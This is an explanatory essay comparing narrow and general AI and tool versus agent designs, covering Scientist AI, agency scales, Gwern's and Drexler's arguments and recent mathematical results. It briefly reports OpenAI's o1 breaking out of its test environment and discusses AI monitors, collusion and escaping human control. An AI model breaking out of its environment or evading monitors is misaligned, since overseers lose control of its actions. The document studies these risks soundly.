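During pretraining, a language model learns to assign accurate probabilities to the next word. Its score depends only on the text, not on anything that happens in the world after it makes a prediction. It can therefore learn a great deal about chess, medicine and war without acquiring a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to report accurate probabilities does not. If an event has a true probability p and the classifier reports q, its expected error under the usual training measure is

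−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. Suppose the developers of a cancer detector double the weight of the first term because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. The lowest error is then at q = 2p / (1 + p), so a scan with a 10% chance of cancer gets a score of 18%. By this definition the detector now has a preference, although all it can do about it is report a higher number.

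A raw pretrained language model resembles the unweighted classifier, but few people use a raw model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. This makes a commercial chatbot somewhat goal-directed, so it is no longer a pure predictor. Even without that training, a program can direct a model toward a goal by putting the goal in the prompt at every step and carrying out whatever the model writes.

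Bengio and colleagues base agency on three "pillars", each a matter of degree: goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A pretrained model can have broad intelligence with almost no goal-directedness or affordances. A narrow system can still be agentic. A robotaxi, for example, has strong goals and can take consequential actions, but its intelligence is limited to driving. It has to reach the destination, avoid collisions and obey traffic laws, and it can practise these skills over millions of simulated miles without learning anything about tax or chemistry.

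### Published scales for agency and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate a system on four scales, each running from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy (A) is the ability to act without outside direction. The levels are adapted from those the car industry uses for automated driving. A system at A.1 automates a single task while a person directly oversees all the others, and one at A.4 does everything itself in certain circumstances.
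- Efficacy (E) combines how much a system can change with where it acts. The same degree of control counts for least in a simulation, more when people carry out the system's suggestions, and most in the physical world.
- Goal complexity (GC) runs from a single goal pursued directly (GC.1) to many subgoals that the system has to order and balance (GC.4). At GC.5 it can also create goals of its own.
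- Generality (G) starts with one task (G.1), then a family of related tasks (G.2) and several different domains (G.3). G.4 covers most human cognitive domains and G.5 all of them.

An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind has fewer dimensions. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade performance against skilled adults and divide systems into narrow and general. They grade autonomy separately, by the role a system plays for its user: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. In their view, greater capability "unlocks" the higher roles, but people still choose which one to use. A company could, for example, use a very capable general system only as a consultant.

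Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that dividing systems into narrow and general hides the degrees of generality between them. There is also no settled list of tasks for measuring generality, and Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their scheme, starts from a taxonomy of human cognition because existing tests do not cover its full breadth.

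Aguirre defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he bases his policy proposals on that combination. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that have all three, and give more limited systems safe harbours from that liability. He still counts some agents as tools, since the table of definitions on his essay's website, Keep The Future Human, lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as an example of tool AI.

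None of these schemes measures the breadth of a model's training data. Morris and colleagues leave it out because they want to classify systems by what they can do, not how they came to do it. A high generality score therefore does not show that a model was broadly pretrained, although today's most general systems all were.

### Four systems on the scales

The scores for Waymo's robotaxi come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The other scores in this table are judgements based on their definitions and the closest systems they profiled. The last column applies the roles that Morris and colleagues describe.

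| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 | Expert |
| Mammography reader | A.1 | E.2 | GC.1 at most | G.1 | Tool |
| General model answering one medical question | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 | Consultant |
| Forecaster that runs searches and sub-agents | A.3 | E.2 | GC.4 | G.3 | Consultant |

The robotaxi scores high on autonomy because it drives without human control, although it may ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. Its efficacy is high because it moves a heavy object among people and cannot undo a collision. It must balance safety, speed, traffic rules and comfort, but only within driving, so its generality is only G.2. Waymo's use of Gemini doesn't raise that score, since the finished taxi still only drives. Morris and colleagues expect a car that can drive itself anywhere to count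 as narrow AI that outperforms at least 99% of skilled adults. Waymo's crash record cannot confirm that its taxis reach this level, because the benchmark is the average for human drivers.

The mammography software from the Swedish trial affects patients only through the radiologists who use its scores. It performs one task and makes no plans. If its developers trained it purely to give accurate probabilities, its goal complexity could be zero.

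A general model answering one medical question most closely resembles ChatGPT-3.5, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled without tools. A newer model would probably score higher on goal complexity, where they marked ChatGPT-3.5 down for lacking explicit reasoning, and perhaps on generality. Its autonomy in this use would stay low because a doctor asks the question, reads the answer and decides what to do.

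The forecaster uses the same kind of model, but it decides what to search for, reads the results and starts sub-agents, which are copies of a model that each investigate part of the question. The nearest profile is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which has the same autonomy, goal complexity and generality but an efficacy of E.3, because it can operate other software. A forecaster that only reads web pages and returns a probability has less effect on its environment. If its owner gave it a trading account, its efficacy would rise without any change to the model's weights. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing a system for each deployment.

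The two autonomy measures give different results for the forecaster. By role, it is a consultant like the question-answering model, because it works only when a person calls on it. It rates as more autonomous on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it chooses many of its own steps once it starts. The word "autonomous" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which measure they mean.

### The case for keeping them apart

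Bengio and colleagues propose building Scientist AI, a very knowledgeable system with no goals. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act to escape human control, so removing one of these should prevent most such dangers. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and, as a second safeguard, limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

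The design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that Y is the answer to a question X. In principle it computes

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, θ) P(θ | D),

where D is the data and the sum runs over every theory θ. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short. Suppose two theories deserve equal weight, and one gives a proposed action a 1% chance of causing harm while the other gives it 60%. A system that had settled on the first theory would approve the action. Averaging them gives 30.5%, which most people would consider far too high. Scientist AI could therefore check the actions that other AI systems propose, as well as help human researchers.

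The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. It treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and then tries to explain why. This is meant to let it learn about people's goals and lies without imitating them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a formal condition called consequence invariance. Training may penalise the predictor for inaccurate forecasts, but never for what happens after people act on them. A predictor that always gives the same answer satisfies this condition, so accuracy has to come from the rest of the training. Outsiders would find it hard to demonstrate a violation from a finished model's answers alone, so the condition is not a practical test for such a model.

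One objection is that predictions can change the world even if the predictor has no goals. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast of 5% might have kept them calm and also proved accurate. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the opportunity to steer events, but the forecast may be wrong if people do see it.

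A more practical objection is that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Bengio and colleagues accept this and suggest having another copy of the system block dangerous answers. They say laws and security measures would also be necessary. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio co-leads, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its safety case does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor, though it is researching such agents.

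The full design is also unproven at scale. As of 2025, researchers had tried the necessary inference methods only on short theories within particular fields. A mathematical argument that a disinterested predictor would be safe does not show that anyone can build one as capable as today's general models.

In the meantime, developers can limit agency in simpler ways. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an agent on one task, or distilling it from a general model, and restricting its actions to that domain. Distillation limits what a system knows rather than how much it acts. For example, Waymo's onboard model is distilled, and it drives the car. Restricting a system's tools limits its actions more directly, but the owner can usually lift the restrictions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow systems could still collude.

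### The case that tools become agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not keep powerful AI in an advisory role. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea of tool AI in the early 2010s. Karnofsky observed that a tool and an agent can share the same first step, calculating which action would best achieve an aim. The tool then shows that action to a person, whereas the agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but does not drive the car.

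Gwern argues on economic grounds that the person becomes a bottleneck. If human approval takes a fraction h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. When approval takes half the time, the limit is a factor of two. People also usually want a result, such as being at their destination without having driven there, rather than advice about how to get it. As the AI improves, human checks may add more mistakes than they catch. Gwern's example is chess played by human-computer teams, where human errors increasingly decided games from about 2007.

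The Swedish mammography trial kept one of the two radiologists on every image as a safeguard, which limited the possible saving in reading work to about half. The trial saved 44%, so this human reading made up almost all of the work that remained. Hospitals have good reasons to keep it, including legal liability and the risk of a fault that affects thousands of women at once. Gwern accepts that regulation and fears of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to adopt them to persist.

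The essay's less familiar argument is that agency also makes a system better at answering questions. A model that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult can learn more from the same effort. For example, a model trying to locate a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1,000 to within one unit would need on the order of a thousand randomly chosen examples, but only ten if it can choose each one to halve the remaining range. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

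Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so the set of possible agents, A, includes every possible tool, T. If V measures performance, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T.

The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool. But the proof compares the best possible systems, which training may not produce. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also does not cover safety unless V accounts for the harm that actions cause.

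The medical agents support the claim that choosing actions improves answers. MIRA ordered more blood tests than the board-certified physicians and diagnosed more patients correctly. AMIE did better in long video consultations when a separate agent decided what to ask or examine next. But most of the diagnostic ability of Microsoft's panel of roles came from the general model itself. Learned weather models do very well without choosing any actions, although one that could decide where to send weather balloons might do better.

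These gains also required much less than general agency. Gwern counts focusing on part of an image as an action, but that changes nothing outside the computer. MIRA could order tests only from a permitted list. xAI averaged eight separate forecasts, which adds no agency because no forecast affects the next. LawZero goes further and separates the search from the predictor. Ordinary code that people can inspect runs the searches and tools, and a guardrail withholds risky answers. The complete system still acts, but the part with broad knowledge need not have goals. It is still unclear whether this arrangement can compete with an agent trained end-to-end.

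Other arguments concern what happens inside the tool. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal. The AI may be the most effective resource the user has, so the best plan may be to let it act. The user can reject such plans or rule them out in advance, but only if they can recognise them, which could be difficult when a plan is long and technical.

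*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is evidence of unexpected initiative in a general model that already had a task and tools, but it doesn't show that pretraining alone would have produced the behaviour.

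However, broad pretraining does seem to make general agency easier to build. Gwern took the danger of hidden planning in tools more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents despite being trained only to predict text. Text from the web describes how people plan, negotiate, write software and recover from mistakes in many fields. Driving logs contain nothing comparable, so adding a web browser to a robotaxi's driving model would not produce a general assistant.

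### What one kind of generality shows about the other

GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 on medical exams, showing that a broadly trained model could answer a specialist's questions. The result does not show whether GPT-4 could manage a patient's care for a month, because the exams never required it to keep track of a goal or recover from its own mistakes. Waymo's millions of driverless miles show that a system can act reliably for long periods, but this evidence is limited to driving.

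Broad competence is still some evidence that a model could become a general agent. A model that answers well in many fields has much of the knowledge such an agent would need, and its owner can add tools in far less time than pretraining took. A test without tools can therefore understate how capably the model could act when deployed with them. Success in a robotaxi is much weaker evidence, because a driving system would still need knowledge of everything outside driving.

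Researchers can isolate the effect of added agency by keeping the model fixed and varying its tools, memory and freedom to choose steps. To isolate the effect of broad pretraining, they can keep the scaffold fixed and vary the pretraining data. Metaculus's plain bots come close to this second test, since they use different general models with the same prompt and search procedure. But those models also differ in size and later training, so researchers cannot attribute the whole difference in performance to broader data.

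## Does the trend refute the claim that narrow AI makes general AI unnecessary?

The move to foundation models refutes one version of the sufficiency argument, that systems trained within a single field can supply everything people want from AI, because general-purpose models have succeeded in medical advice and in forecasting world events. It does little to weaken another version, that people can do without a general agent, because none of the seven cases needed one.

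### From specialised machines to AI services

Karl von Wendt defends the stricter version in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. He points out that most existing technology is specialised. A car can't fly and a helicopter is impractical for a trip to the supermarket, yet the world they helped create would look magical to someone from the 17th century. He expects the same of specialised AI, and he considers AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, far more valuable to humanity than language models. He concedes that many narrow systems might cost more to develop than one self-improving AGI, and would achieve less than an AGI that shared human values. He still prefers them because nobody knows how to give an AGI those values.

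Aguirre's version allows much more, because his tool AI includes some general-purpose models. In *Keep the Future Human*, he also accepts systems made of parts that are highly capable and general in combination, provided they are under strict human control. He admits that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can wait until AGI can be built safely, and that almost everyone will still benefit then.

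*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes the most detailed alternative to a general agent, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and stops once it delivers the result. Some services develop other services. They help people define what a new system should do, then design, train, test and upgrade it. As these development services improve, the collection can expand to cover any task, including at a superhuman level, although no single system does everything or rewrites itself.

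Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator would benefit from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is still only to translate text. Separating products from the systems that develop them also lets engineers test a fixed product before release. An AGI agent would put the same functions inside one self-modifying system, where they would be harder to inspect. Drexler concludes that such agents offer "no compelling value".

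The common argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Narrow systems already serve the uses of AI that people value.
2. Those systems are not general agents.
3. The same will be true of whatever else people want from AI.
4. General AI is therefore unnecessary.

### How the premises fare

Narrow systems serve some of today's uses, including mammography, hurricane forecasting and robotaxis, if "narrow" includes domain foundation models. Written medical advice is the clearest counterexample, because the products sold to doctors run on language models, and none of the leading systems learned from medical text alone. For a fixed question about a photograph, a narrow system only has to be good enough, and IDx-DR did not get worse at detecting diabetic retinopathy when GPT-4 appeared. But a doctor's written question can involve any drug, disease or detail of a patient's life. A system that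 understands such questions has already learned a great deal outside medicine.

The case of driving is less clear. Aguirre himself notes that driving is a narrow task in name only, and that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough. Waymo and Nvidia seem to agree, since both use models with general pretraining, but neither has published a test of how much safer that pretraining makes a car.

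The premise that these systems are not general agents holds in all seven cases, but only as a description of how people use them. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize on the future of AI, argued that a network with frozen weights can't carry out a plan in stages because it can't remember which steps it has completed. Scaffolds have since removed that obstacle by keeping a written record and feeding it back to the model. Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. The second restriction would make a system much less useful in medicine, where doctors often want to know what to do.

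Drexler himself writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build AGI unless others actively prevent it.

The third premise extends a pattern from today's uses to all future ones. Drexler gives the best defence of it, which is that if a collection of services can develop new ones, nobody has to list future needs in advance. But this defence changes the conclusion, because Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A complete set of services would therefore itself be general AI, measured by the range of tasks it could do. His argument can show at most that nobody needs to put all those abilities into one agent.

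Something would still have to coordinate the services. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes a division of labour modelled on large institutions. Competing AI models draft plans, people choose among them with the help of AI critics, specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and other systems monitor the results. He points out that institutions build spacecraft that reach the Moon although no single person understands every part of the work. But every member of such an institution is already a general agent, so its success does not show that narrow parts would be enough.

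Even if all three premises are true, calling AGI unnecessary can obscure the harm of delaying it. Someone with an incurable disease might not call AGI unnecessary if it would bring a cure ten years sooner. Aguirre's case for waiting depends on how many people the delay would harm and how much safer the later system would be. If ten more years of research left the danger unchanged, the delay would have harmed those people without making AGI safer. Evidence about robotaxis and weather forecasts can't establish how much harm a delay would cause or how much safety it would add.

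### Better, cheaper and necessary

The trend supports the claim that general models perform better, but only in some fields, mainly those that the public web covers well. That claim is separate from the claims that general models are cheaper to build and maintain and that they are necessary, although people often treat all three as one.

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett argues that general models can be cheaper than separate systems, and that Drexler's report missed the importance of foundation models. He imagines that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. Ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion with separate systems, but only $1.009 trillion with a general model.

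Drexler largely accepted the point about specialisation in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of his report. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many of them. His new principle was "Generality facilitates specialization." He also conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, although he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable than a well-organised set of task-focused ones.

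Barnett's figures are hypothetical and assume that a narrow system needs about as much investment as a general one, but some need far less. According to Aguirre, training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so a thousand systems of that size would take about 1% of GPT-4's total. Most of the expense was in the decades of laboratory work that produced the protein structures AlphaFold learned from. A general model saves the most when every narrow system would otherwise have to learn the same large body of background knowledge, such as a language.

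Running costs can also make a narrow system cheaper overall. Suppose a narrow system costs $10 million to build and adapting a general model costs $100,000, but the general model costs one cent more per request. The $9.9 million saving disappears after 990 million requests. A hospital might never make that many, but a popular search engine could within a day. Barnett expects developers to lower running costs by compressing the general model after adapting it, which makes the product narrow again.

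*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicted that, with equal data and computing power, a thousand narrow networks would outperform one AGI at any real business or military objective. That prediction now looks half right, since it fits weather forecasting and medical imaging so far, but not medical advice. The essay also predicted that people would prove they could build AGI and then never bother with it, which underestimated how strongly companies would pursue general systems.

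The trend gives the least support to the claim that general AI is necessary. Proving this for a given task would require showing that no narrower system could do it well enough, which can't be inferred from a ranking of existing systems. The claim is false for weather forecasts and breast screening. It is most plausible for open-ended questions in ordinary language, where even Lang1, the hospital model that beat much larger general ones, learned mostly from general text. But these questions seem to require broad training, which a system can have without being a general agent.

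A company that doesn't need a general model will still choose one if it works better or costs less, so competition could produce AGI even if the sufficiency argument is correct. This is why Aguirre goes beyond persuasion and proposes legal limits on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI, enforced partly through the chips themselves.

### Narrow systems that depend on general ones

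Giving up general models would also mean giving up the narrow systems built from them. Waymo's driving system, the leading AI forecasters and the products sold to doctors all depend on general language models to some degree, so people who want these systems have a reason to keep those models.

Supporters of tool AI often rely on general models too. Aguirre notes approvingly that developers already distil smaller, specialised models from larger ones. He expects that developers with a limited computing budget might spend half of it on general pretraining and half on a narrower range of tasks. Tegmark's plan depends on a general model even more directly. In the talk that Nextgov reported, he proposed that people specify what a tool should do and a powerful but untrusted AI then write the tool, along with a proof that it meets the specification. People would not have to understand the code, because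 checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

If writing such tools and proofs takes a superhuman programmer, Tegmark's plan would require something close to the AI he wants to prevent. He could answer that this programmer would only need to return code and never act. However, a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Engineers can specify exactly what it means to sort a list, but specifying what it means to drive safely past a school is much harder.

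Weather models and approved imaging devices are the best evidence that narrow AI can work without general models. ECMWF's model was trained without text, and the FDA approved IDx-DR before GPT-2 existed. But these products depend on other resources, such as decades of physics-based modelling for the weather models and images labelled by specialists for the devices. This evidence therefore extends to other fields with large archives of measurements, but not to medical advice or forecasts of wars.

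Another answer is to keep today's general models and stop making them more capable. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought models of GPT-4's size could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" with further fine-tuning. Developers could still distil specialised products from existing models, so society would lose only the improvements that better general models would have brought.

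Those improvements can be large, as the newer Gemini's gains in diagnostic interviews showed. "Today's level" also keeps rising. Webb was talking about GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. A limit on size or computation would not stop the rise, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same resources. Stopping now would not keep general models from acting as agents, since they already do so when developers give them tools and a goal.

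Barnett warns that relying on a few general models could let a flaw in one base model spread to products throughout the economy, although he adds that a handful of developers may be easier to control. In comments on his Alignment Forum post, also titled *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader argued that copies of GPT-4 share so much that they resemble a single entity more than an economy of services. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service that did not plot or coordinate with its copies. Another commenter recalled Drexler saying that he could imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

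Drexler's design relies on independent systems to criticise and monitor each other. If the planner, the critic and the monitor all come from one base model, they may miss the same mistakes. When AI models graded medical answers, GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own. Drexler thinks developers can make models more diverse through different training and prompts, but that diversity is harder to assume when the models share a base.

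### Beyond three familiar fields

Driving, medicine and forecasting are a biased sample of what people want from AI. All three involve long-established tasks, and someone usually finds out whether the car crashed, the diagnosis was right or the event happened. Developers of narrow systems need such feedback. In open-ended research, people may not know what a good answer looks like, or even which question to ask. Success in the three fields is therefore weak evidence about whether narrow AI would be enough for such research.

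AlphaFold is the strongest evidence that narrow AI can make general AI unnecessary. It largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which biologists had worked on for half a century, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But few research problems have had so much groundwork done. Biologists had already defined the question, agreed on the form of an answer and determined well over 100,000 structures by experiment.

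Mathematics provides the best evidence on the other side. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. By 2026 general models were solving research problems. One of them was a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if someone places n dots on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least

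n^(1 + δ)

such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Telegraph India's *OpenAI solved an 80-year-old puzzle* quotes the company as saying that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, and not from one trained specifically for mathematics or given a scaffold for searching through proofs.

*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released to the public, proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. The prompt included an instruction not to give up. The conjecture states that in any network where every link lies on a loop, one can choose a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

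A much larger set of results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced work by an internal frontier model in many areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems (roughly 9%). OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result rises to about $1,100 to $10,800, which is still cheap compared with months of a mathematician's time.

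These results are strong evidence against the idea that research will need only field-specific systems. Telegraph India suggests that breadth helped, because a model can draw on dozens of branches of mathematics while most mathematicians specialise in one or two. This is plausible but untested, since nobody has compared these models with one trained as intensively on mathematics alone. OpenAI's statement about general-purpose training referred to the model that solved Erdős's problem, so the October results are less direct evidence on this point.

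The same results are much weaker evidence that research needs a general agent. OpenAI gave the model each problem, and the job ended with a proof that experts or a computer could check. Drexler's translator also applies broad knowledge to a bounded task. Much other research has no such endpoint. A biologist may spend months on an experiment, find that it has failed for an unexpected reason and decide to study something else.

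An agent that could run a whole research project might finish sooner than a series of services that need people to make a choice at every stage. The agent might also pursue a mistaken idea for months before anyone noticed. AlphaFold and the mathematical proofs can't show which approach would work better, because in both cases people had already decided what to look for.
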